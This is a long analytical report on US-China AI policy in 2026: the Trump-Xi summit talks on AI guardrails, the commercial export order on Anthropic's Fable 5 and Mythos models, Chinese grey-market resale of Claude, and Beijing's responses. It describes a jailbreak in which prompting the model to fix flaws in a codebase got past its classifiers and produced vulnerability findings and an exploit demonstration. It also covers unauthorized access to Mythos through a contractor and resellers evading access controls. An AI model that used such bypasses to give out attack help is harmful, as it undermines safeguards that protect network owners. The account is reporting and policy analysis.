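American officials were more open when they briefed reporters that weekend. They wanted "a channel of communication" on AI but had not decided its form, according to Hunnicutt and Bose (2026), in *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade*. One official said the leaders' meeting was a chance to open the conversation and see whether to set up a channel. The leaders had to divide their time among AI, the war in Iran, Taiwan, nuclear weapons and a deal on critical minerals. Talcott (2026), in *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*, reported that the administration was playing down expectations for the trip.

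The Times published its story about the refusal on 12 May. Bessent then met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in South Korea to make final preparations, with Liao Min present, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Trump landed in Beijing on 13 May, and the main talks took place over the next two days.

AI had been publicly on the agenda for 18 days when the Times story appeared, so the story cannot have put it there. The private exchange in Singapore is harder to rule out as an influence, because it took place on an unpublished date in April and may have come before the Treasury official's statement. Alarm at the National Security Council could have made the White House more eager to talk, but no official or reporter has described such a link, and the officials who briefed the press gave other reasons.

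### What the two governments said they had agreed

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a CNBC interview on 14 May, during the summit. He said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for America to keep its lead over China. He thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because, as Fudan University quotes him, "we are in the lead", and he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead.

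Bessent's explanation is incomplete, because America was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks were disappointing, and in 2025, when there were no talks. He was speaking to an American audience, and describing the talks as a product of American strength helped him explain why a government that accused China of copying American models was now holding talks with it. Anthropic, which published its 2028 paper on competition with China the same day, also argued that talks would go better if the United States was well ahead.

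Trump was vaguer on the flight home. He told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones. When a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, Trump answered "Could be, yeah."

The Chinese government at first said even less. On 15 May a journalist from the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi asked whether the leaders' talks had produced any results on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied only that everyone should promote open and inclusive development of AI, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*.

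Four days later, Guo clearly answered a similar question from the state broadcaster CCTV. He said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*. State media often ask questions at these briefings that let the ministry make a planned announcement. Beijing may have needed the four days to settle its wording, or may have wanted Trump to leave first.

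Washington did not publish a matching statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, farm purchases, rare earths, Iran, North Korea, and new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the Chinese account did not explicitly mention AI either, and finds little sign of progress on the main technology disputes.

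The omission does not prove that the leaders barely discussed AI. The White House also left out Taiwan, though Trump said he and Xi had talked about it a lot. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Liu compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine about how the relationship should work. A promise to hold talks on AI was not much use for either purpose. Liu also notes that the new trade board will deal with "non-sensitive goods", which excludes AI and advanced chips.

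Guo and Bessent both said there would be talks, but they described different purposes. Guo said that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, should work together to improve AI governance for the benefit of the whole world. Bessent described the United States as the leader and China as the follower, and said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and then spread them to other countries. Chinese officials are very unlikely to have agreed to that version. Guo described a dialogue and did not mention a protocol, so Bessent may have announced something that Beijing had only agreed to discuss.

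The two governments' written accounts did not agree until September, when Xi visited Washington. The talks had not taken place by 21 July, when the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials hoped to hold them before that visit. On 25 and 26 September the two governments published almost the same text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments said they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text used the term AI.

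### Keeping strong models from non-state actors

Bessent's stated aim suited both governments because it did not require either to stop any of its own hacking. Fudan University notes that it moved the conversation from military and intelligence rivalry to a shared threat. Trump made the reason fairly plain on the flight home when he said that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, that Xi had raised American ones, and that "what they do, we do too". He also said he had told Xi that America did a lot to China that China did not know about.

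A protocol on criminals and terrorists would not have reassured a Chinese official worried about Mythos, because it would not have stopped an American agency from using the model to search Chinese networks for flaws. It also would not have settled whether Chinese banks could use American models to defend themselves, and the request in Singapore may have been for that kind of access.

Taken literally, the aim would also have required far more of Chinese companies than of American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can turn customers away, but almost all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. They warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold back its industry. Z.ai still published the weights of GLM-5.3 three months after the May understanding.

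### How much Mythos mattered

Mythos appears to have helped revive the talks, judging by the timing and Bessent's remarks. Before the summit he told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model", according to Fudan University. He can only have meant Mythos Preview. At the summit he told CNBC to expect similar jumps from Google and OpenAI, which made the problem look bigger than one company's product.

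MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement the turning point for efforts to restart the talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute was more cautious. In DigiChina's collection of short expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, she thought Mythos had at least partly driven the momentum in the days before the summit, because it turned a rather abstract conversation about AI governance into one about specific weaknesses in computer networks.

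The officials' statements are a little less clear. According to the Reuters story in Republic World, White House officials acknowledged that systems like Mythos made a channel with China essential. But three days earlier, Hunnicutt and Bose reported that Trump's aides were increasingly concerned about advanced models that China was developing, and their report does not mention Mythos. The officials could easily have had both concerns. On the day Trump arrived, Singer argued for talks on the grounds that if an American company could build such a model in April, a Chinese one would probably do so before long.

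Trump and Xi would probably have discussed AI even without Mythos, because Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China, Congress was considering tighter controls, and the White House was angry about distillation. But the administration had argued with Beijing over these trade and security issues for a year without wanting a dialogue on safety. Mythos is the most plausible reason it now wanted one.

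According to Lee, Mythos also changed minds in Beijing. Chinese officials first suspected that it was American hype, or an excuse for restricting China's access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed. The market research firm IDC China warned that excluding Chinese companies from Mythos could deepen a "generational gap" in defence, Republic World reported. If Lee is right, being left out gave Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

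### What the refusal could have changed

China would have known it was being left out even without the refusal in Singapore. Beijing learned from the refusal only that Anthropic would not make an exception for an informal request.

The refusal could still have had some effect. After an unofficial request to a company failed, China might have thought an official channel to the company's government would be more useful, and by early May it was reportedly proposing one. The timing fits, but the proposal is just as easy to explain without the request in Singapore, because Washington had already said that AI was on the agenda and Beijing had to choose someone to discuss it.

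The two governments probably learned little from the Times story. American officials already knew about the exchange, and Beijing may well have known too. The story was news to members of Congress and the public. After 12 May, any offer of access to Mythos would have looked like a reward for the approach in Singapore, but there is no sign that the administration had been considering one.

The story could also have affected how each side saw the other's interest in talks. An American official who already distrusted Beijing could take the request as proof that China wanted the model itself, and that its interest in safety was a way to get it. A Chinese official could conclude from the refusal that the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of a tool while keeping its benefits for themselves. Both readings are reasonable, but nobody involved in the summit is on record as having drawn either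 one from the Singapore meeting.

On 10 May American officials were considering whether to set up a channel, and by 19 May both governments had said they would talk. The plan therefore became firmer in the week after the Times story appeared on 12 May. The public list of topics did get shorter, since Bessent mentioned non-state actors but not autonomous weapons, which had been part of the plan reported by the Journal. That omission more likely reflects the two governments' reluctance to discuss their armed forces than anything Anthropic did.

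Press coverage around the summit also suggests that the refusal played a small role. The Reuters preview in Republic World appeared a day after the Times story and covered China's exclusion from Mythos, but not the request in Singapore. MacCarthy and Schonander mention the request in one sentence. They write that Dario Amodei refused it, though they may be using the chief executive's name to mean the company.

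The Times relied at least partly on US officials for the story, and anyone in the government who opposed concessions to China had a reason to make the request public that week. But no evidence of a deliberate leak has come out, and the timing could also be explained by reporters looking for stories about China just before a summit.

### Was there anything to gain from talking?

Singer thought the Trump administration was right to raise AI in Beijing. In his view, Chinese experts now took the most extreme risks seriously, which had not been true of both sides in Geneva. He compared testing an AI model to crash-testing a car, except that neither country has settled on standard tests and a model keeps changing after its release. He hoped talks would speed up the science of testing, but he did not expect them to end the competition or think they should.

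MacCarthy and Schonander also welcomed the dialogue but wanted it to stay modest. They borrowed the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Technical experts from each government would regularly explain how they test for and reduce a few specific dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each country would then take whatever precautions it thought sensible, without demanding anything in return.

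Others wanted more. Chris McGuire, who favours tighter chip controls, argued for agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, suggested a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas were premature because the two governments did not trust each other enough.

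Their own design addresses what went wrong in Geneva, because if neither side can trade safety measures for chips, there is less point in sending diplomats to ask for chips. But talks without commitments may not change what anyone does. The results also depend on who attends. There were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, who would bring authority but not technical knowledge.

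Triolo came closest to supporting what the Chinese representative had asked for. Shortly after the summit, he wrote for DigiChina that Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of models like Mythos. By July, MacCarthy and Schonander were quoting his view that such access had become "politically radioactive" in the United States. They accepted that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but wanted to keep it off the agenda.

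American sceptics doubted that the talks were worth having. Semafor reported that some thought a dialogue could backfire, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines. Sceptics usually suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to seek access to American technology and relief from chip controls. What happened in Geneva supports this, and so does the request in Singapore if the Chinese government was behind it. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group also saw the summit as a crucial opportunity for Beijing to get Washington to stop the MATCH Act, a bill that would tighten American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

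Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best, with a reported limit of 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in total. By late May, however, Nvidia had not delivered any. Lee said this was because security officials in Beijing feared becoming dependent on American technology. The Fudan scholars put more of the blame on Washington's conditions, which included a share of the revenue and testing in the United States, where Chinese officials feared someone might tamper with the chips.

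If Beijing had mainly wanted American chips, it would probably have accepted these terms. It seems to have wanted the export controls lifted, especially those on the equipment it needs to make its own chips. The sceptics are therefore right that it wanted relief, but a few shipments of Nvidia chips would not have secured its cooperation on safety. It is also unclear whether Chinese officials pressed for relief in May. Trump first said that the H200 had not come up and then that it had, while his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not a major topic.

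Many Chinese analysts suspected the opposite, that Washington would use safety talks to restrain China. Shortly before the summit, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal accused the West of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in Track 2 talks, told Reuters more politely that China probably hoped America would distinguish between governing AI and containing China's technology. The Fudan scholars read Bessent's remark about American values as a sign that Washington wanted to write the world's rules.

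The same scholars still wanted the dialogue because they thought it could keep competition from turning into a crisis. They called chips the most easily verified test of either side's sincerity, which is close to the bargain that Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all rejected. An official dialogue could therefore run into the same disagreement as in Geneva, even with better experts.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, avoided the argument about chips with a more limited proposal for a hotline on which either government could report a suspected AI incident without blaming the other. The communication channel agreed in September resembles it, though American officials have complained that China often did not answer the two countries' existing military hotline.

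## Did people in China get access anyway, and why did Washington step in?

Many people in China used Claude during 2026 despite Anthropic's ban, and some tried Claude Fable 5 before it went offline in June. There is no public evidence that anyone there used Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. On 12 June Washington took control of foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, mainly because Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. One anonymous source said that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was also part of the reason.

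### Claude's users in China

Claude was especially popular with programmers. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) reports that Afra Wang, who writes the newsletter Concurrent, met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and found none who used a Chinese coding tool. They mentioned Claude more than any other model. Wang admitted the sample was probably biased, but academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said much the same in WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

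Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who studies the resale of Western AI in China, told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that the gap was obvious in coding. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that politics deterred few Chinese users, and that mostly Americans consider a product tainted because it comes from a rival.

This demand supports a large resale trade. Sellers offer Claude accounts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram, while other resellers supply start-ups and professional users. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where one occupant said six of the roughly 30 tenants were selling access to American models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges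 in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the market had expanded rapidly.

One building in the part of Beijing most likely to have such sellers isn't enough to estimate the size of the trade, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of Claude's users in China. But sellers who rent offices evidently don't expect much trouble from the Chinese police.

Resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, but buyers often don't get the model they paid for. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 of these services and found that many secretly substituted other models. A model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, while the real one scored almost 84 per cent. Some resellers also collect customers'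 data. A programmer could therefore give a reseller an employer's private code and get answers from a cheaper model, possibly a Chinese one.

The trade also weakens the monitoring that AI companies use to catch criminals, because Anthropic may see only the reseller's account and not the person behind it. In ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Qian warned that resale makes harmful use harder to trace, including use unrelated to the rivalry between the United States and China. Qian also found that the trade feeds criminal markets that exploit ordinary people, many already disadvantaged.

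### Did anyone in China get Mythos?

Resellers could get ordinary Claude because Anthropic sells it to the public in supported countries. Mythos Preview was not on sale, so the size of the trade in Claude accounts is weak evidence of whether Mythos reached China.

The best-documented leak of Mythos Preview was to a small group in a private online forum, and it has no known connection with China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported it on 21 April. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the story came out, according to Fortune (2026).

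Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity had gone further. The evidence for the leak is therefore strong, but the evidence that the group did not use the model for hacking is weaker because it comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

There is much less evidence that Chinese resellers were offering Mythos in June. WIRED's report on the resale trade that month describes Chinese users trying Fable 5 but mentions no seller of Mythos. Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-fraud organisation that retold WIRED's findings, lists Claude Pro and Claude Max accounts, both ordinary subscriptions, among the goods on sale. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a seller with access to Fable could easily have advertised it as Mythos. Sellers in this market often substitute one model for another, so even an explicit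 offer of Mythos would be weak evidence that the seller had it.

### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A week earlier the White House had issued an executive order on cooperation between AI companies and the government before new releases. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that cooperation was voluntary and that the order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

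On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got the model to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, although it also develops its own models.

Dario Amodei and the administration then held several calls, according to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

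The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

Accounts of the release also differ. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Both could be true if different officials were involved, or if the government asked for a pause after Amazon's warning.

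Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

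### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

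Anthropic calls a jailbreak "universal" if it unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and "narrow" if it unlocks one specific behaviour. The difference matters because Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange, don't only block clearly harmful requests, such as a request to join several exploits into one attack. They also block ambiguous requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities, and many that are probably harmless. A user can therefore get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous.

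Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the least serious category, judging that it gave access only to routine defensive work. That category ranges from jailbreaks that unlock only probably harmless requests to those that reach some ambiguous tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. If that is right, a Chinese model could already give a Chinese hacker everything this jailbreak provided.

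Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders mostly supported its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, reviewed the report Anthropic had shared. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026), she said Amazon's prompts produced output that could help find vulnerabilities, along with test scripts that somebody could turn into a basic exploit. Her description is more cautious than Anthropic's, but the abilities she described fall far short of Mythos's full hacking ability.

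The government still had some reason to worry. Amazon had reported a bypass within two days of the release, and Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who had read Anthropic's April warnings about Mythos Preview could reasonably ask how long Fable 5's safeguards would last. But that concern is about future jailbreaks, and it applies to every company with a similar model.

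### Was China the real reason?

The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which Semafor published on 13 June, the day after the order. Albergotti attributed this to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It was unclear which group had gained access, how it had done so and how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

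The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan wrote that the government suspected the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described a worry that a China-linked group might gain access through the exploit, but said nobody had confirmed this motive. Albergotti's article supports neither version, because it reports that access had already occurred and does not link it to the jailbreak.

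The source may also have mixed up the two models. Chinese users were discussing Fable 5 on social media that week, so it would be no surprise if a China-linked group had tried it. Access to Mythos 5 would have been much more serious, because only vetted partners were supposed to have it.

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. This is weaker evidence for the China explanation than it seems, because he had to cite such a risk to use one of the two legal provisions he relied on. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) shows that the provision applies only where the risk exists. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of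 a Bloomberg story.

The order was also a strange response to a Chinese intrusion. Anthropic already barred users in China, and if the government suspected one group, it could have asked the company to search its records. Instead, Lutnick cut off Britain, Canada and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The jailbreak only partly explains the order, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. Officials probably wanted Fable 5 offline and used export law because it was their quickest tool, even though it only let them restrict foreigners.

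There is better evidence that the jailbreak prompted the order. Sacks gave it as the reason on the record, and an administration official told Axios the same. The order came a day after Jassy's warning, and Commerce lifted it once Anthropic had built a new safeguard against the technique. No published condition required Anthropic to investigate a Chinese intrusion.

On the public evidence, Amazon's warning set off the order, and a general fear of China helps explain why officials took it so seriously. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which suggests that the model's abilities worried him regardless of who was using it. Semafor's story is still plausible, because the April leak shows that outsiders could get into Mythos, and officials could have hidden a lead about China from Anthropic to protect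 an intelligence source.

Some observers suspected a third motive. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep America's best models from Britain. Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made that harder to believe by bringing up the dispute on X the same weekend and saying that events kept proving the Pentagon right.

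Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order could even help China. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many researchers born there, and Marcus expected some of them to go back because of a ban on foreigners.

### How the models came back

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had suitable safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and cited significant progress in the daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 American companies and institutions got access, according to a source cited in Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline.

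The exemption also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees, according to the passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The passage excludes no nationality, so a Chinese citizen working for an approved American company could apparently use Mythos 5, even though a British bank could not. Two weeks earlier Lutnick had barred foreigners as individuals, but now he was choosing which organisations got access, much as Anthropic had done in April.

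On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick issued the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

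In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments mentions China, but the third clearly affects Chinese users. Anthropic also promised to show the government its reports on misuse before publishing them, and Chinese hackers and AI labs feature heavily in those reports.

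Anthropic described Fable 5's return as global, but that still did not include China.

### The July crackdown

On 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was stepping up efforts to keep Chinese companies from using Claude (summarised in Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports*, 2026). The newspaper named Ant, a financial technology company linked to Alibaba, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore business. ByteDance let engineers expense personal subscriptions but did not provide access itself, according to five employees cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

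These practices reportedly broke neither American nor Chinese law. They did break Anthropic's terms, which also exclude Chinese-owned companies abroad.

Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company used identity checks and other evolving systems to detect unauthorised users, and that it had worked to disrupt the resale networks. Osawa reported in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the identity checks required some customers to provide a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reported that Anthropic closed many accounts without warning between late June and early July, including team accounts.

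The crackdown became more controversial when users learned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag people in China. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar called this a March experiment to combat account abuse and distillation. He said stronger safeguards had since replaced it, and Anthropic promised to remove the code in the next release.

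Anthropic had a legitimate reason to look for users breaking its terms. But programmers give Claude Code access to their employers' private files, and secret code in such a tool damages trust even if it only flags a location.

Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July, calling it high-risk, and told them to use its own product, Qoder, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (2026). On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database had warned of a possible backdoor in Claude Code. The security concern was real, but Alibaba also gained users for Qoder, and Anthropic had accused it of large-scale distillation a month before the ban.

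One popular commenter on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, predicted that every big Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. Jeffrey Ding pointed out in ChinAI that this did not happen. He noticed that even the official warning gave users the choice of upgrading to a version without the hidden code, apparently because developers might not give up the tool.

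Qoder has 47.6 per cent of the Chinese market for AI coding tools, according to the research firm IDC. Ding suspected that this figure comes from surveys of companies and reflects the tools they officially provide. Their engineers may prefer Claude.

The crackdown therefore made Claude less convenient and riskier to use in China, but people there kept using it. DeepSeek was still using Claude heavily in July, according to Anthropic, and resellers were still doing good business in October. EconoTimes reported that after Anthropic's updated terms took effect on 12 November, some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. Anthropic's rules restrict access by location and ownership, not citizenship, but outsiders can't tell whether the people who lost their accounts were living in China.

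### Who decides now?

In April Anthropic alone refused the Chinese request, even though Washington would very probably have objected if it had agreed. In June the government formally claimed the power to decide which foreigners could use a model. For a user in China, the rules changed like this:

| Period in 2026 | Who had to agree to access | Penalty for breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| April to 11 June | Anthropic | The user could lose the account |
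| 12 to 30 June | Anthropic and, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department | Anthropic also faced criminal and civil penalties |
| From 1 July | Anthropic | The user could lose the account |

The order changed little for China, which Anthropic already excluded, but it greatly affected everyone else. Anthropic had wanted customers in Britain and Canada, and the government overruled it. The company wrote on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

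Under Lutnick's legal theory, an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, was controlled technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had taken that position. The order also went against the department's advisory opinions on remote access, which were still on its website. According to an export control expert cited by Reuters, the department had never before used its power under the 2018 law to control emerging technologies.

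An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the government could have avoided the problem by arguing that each answer from the model releases controlled information to a foreign user. But Lutnick did not name any such information, and his letter restricted the models themselves.

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department for the facts behind the alleged military intelligence risk and asked whether it had followed the public notice process the law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A few days later Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, claiming "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week after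 the company sued, which left the court with much less to decide. No court is known to have ruled on whether he had the power to issue it.

The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that it set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. As of early December 2026, the department was not known to have reimposed the requirement. Anthropic's autumn filing to investors suggests that no general ban on serving customers linked to China was in force.

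Washington also influenced other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and shared the partners' details with officials. OpenAI was not under an export order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), lawmakers and regulators were still considering export controls and licences for the most powerful models after Fable 5's return, with China as their main concern.

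## How has Beijing responded since the summit?

In the months after the May summit, Chinese officials discussed keeping China's best models from foreigners and complained anonymously that Anthropic was withholding Mythos from China. The two governments held talks on AI in New York on 20 September, and Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Washington that week and in Shenzhen in November. The governments' published accounts of these meetings do not mention Chinese access to American models.

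### Keeping Chinese models at home

In June and early July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. According to Quartz, Reuters reported this on 7 July, citing three people who knew about the talks. The limits could have covered open-weight models, models that companies run on their own servers, and unreleased models. The participants also discussed making the theft or leaking of a company's AI a national security offence, and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI companies. There was no timetable, and the ministry might still have dropped the idea.

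The ministry was holding these meetings around the time Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The research firm Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), published on 8 July, suggests that Beijing had watched the US government control who could use dangerous models and wanted to be able to do the same. That is probably part of the explanation, but the idea is older than the American order. In May a group of Chinese legal scholars proposed sorting AI by sensitivity, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published their conclusions. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source software, while more capable tools would need a security review. Companies would have to keep the most powerful models inside China or not release them to the public.

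Chinese regulations gave officials no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or deciding who could have it, according to Trivium China. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in China, so they hardly apply to a lab that posts its model weights on an American website.

China requires licences to export certain technologies. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Beijing added content-recommendation technology to the list. It could add powerful AI models too, but officials would have to decide whether a free download counts as an export, and someone would have to test how dangerous each model is. Until 2026, China and the United States had mostly restricted chips and other physical goods, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026).

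Officials could still put pressure on companies one at a time, and a Chinese lab would very likely listen if the Commerce Ministry called about an unreleased model. Earlier in 2026 the state planning agency had forced Meta to undo a $2 billion deal for the AI start-up Manus, and the government had told Moonshot and StepFun to get approval before taking American investment. In early June the government extended its scrutiny of cross-border deals involving Chinese capital, technology or data.

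Limits on foreign access would hurt Chinese companies because, as Trivium China explains, their models sell abroad by being good enough and cheap enough for many low-risk jobs. A software firm in Jakarta that built its product on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, could keep the version it had downloaded. But if Beijing withheld the next one, the product would slowly fall behind its competitors, and the firm might well switch to another country's model before then. A ban would also have been awkward for China's diplomacy. On 17 July, ten days after the Reuters story, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

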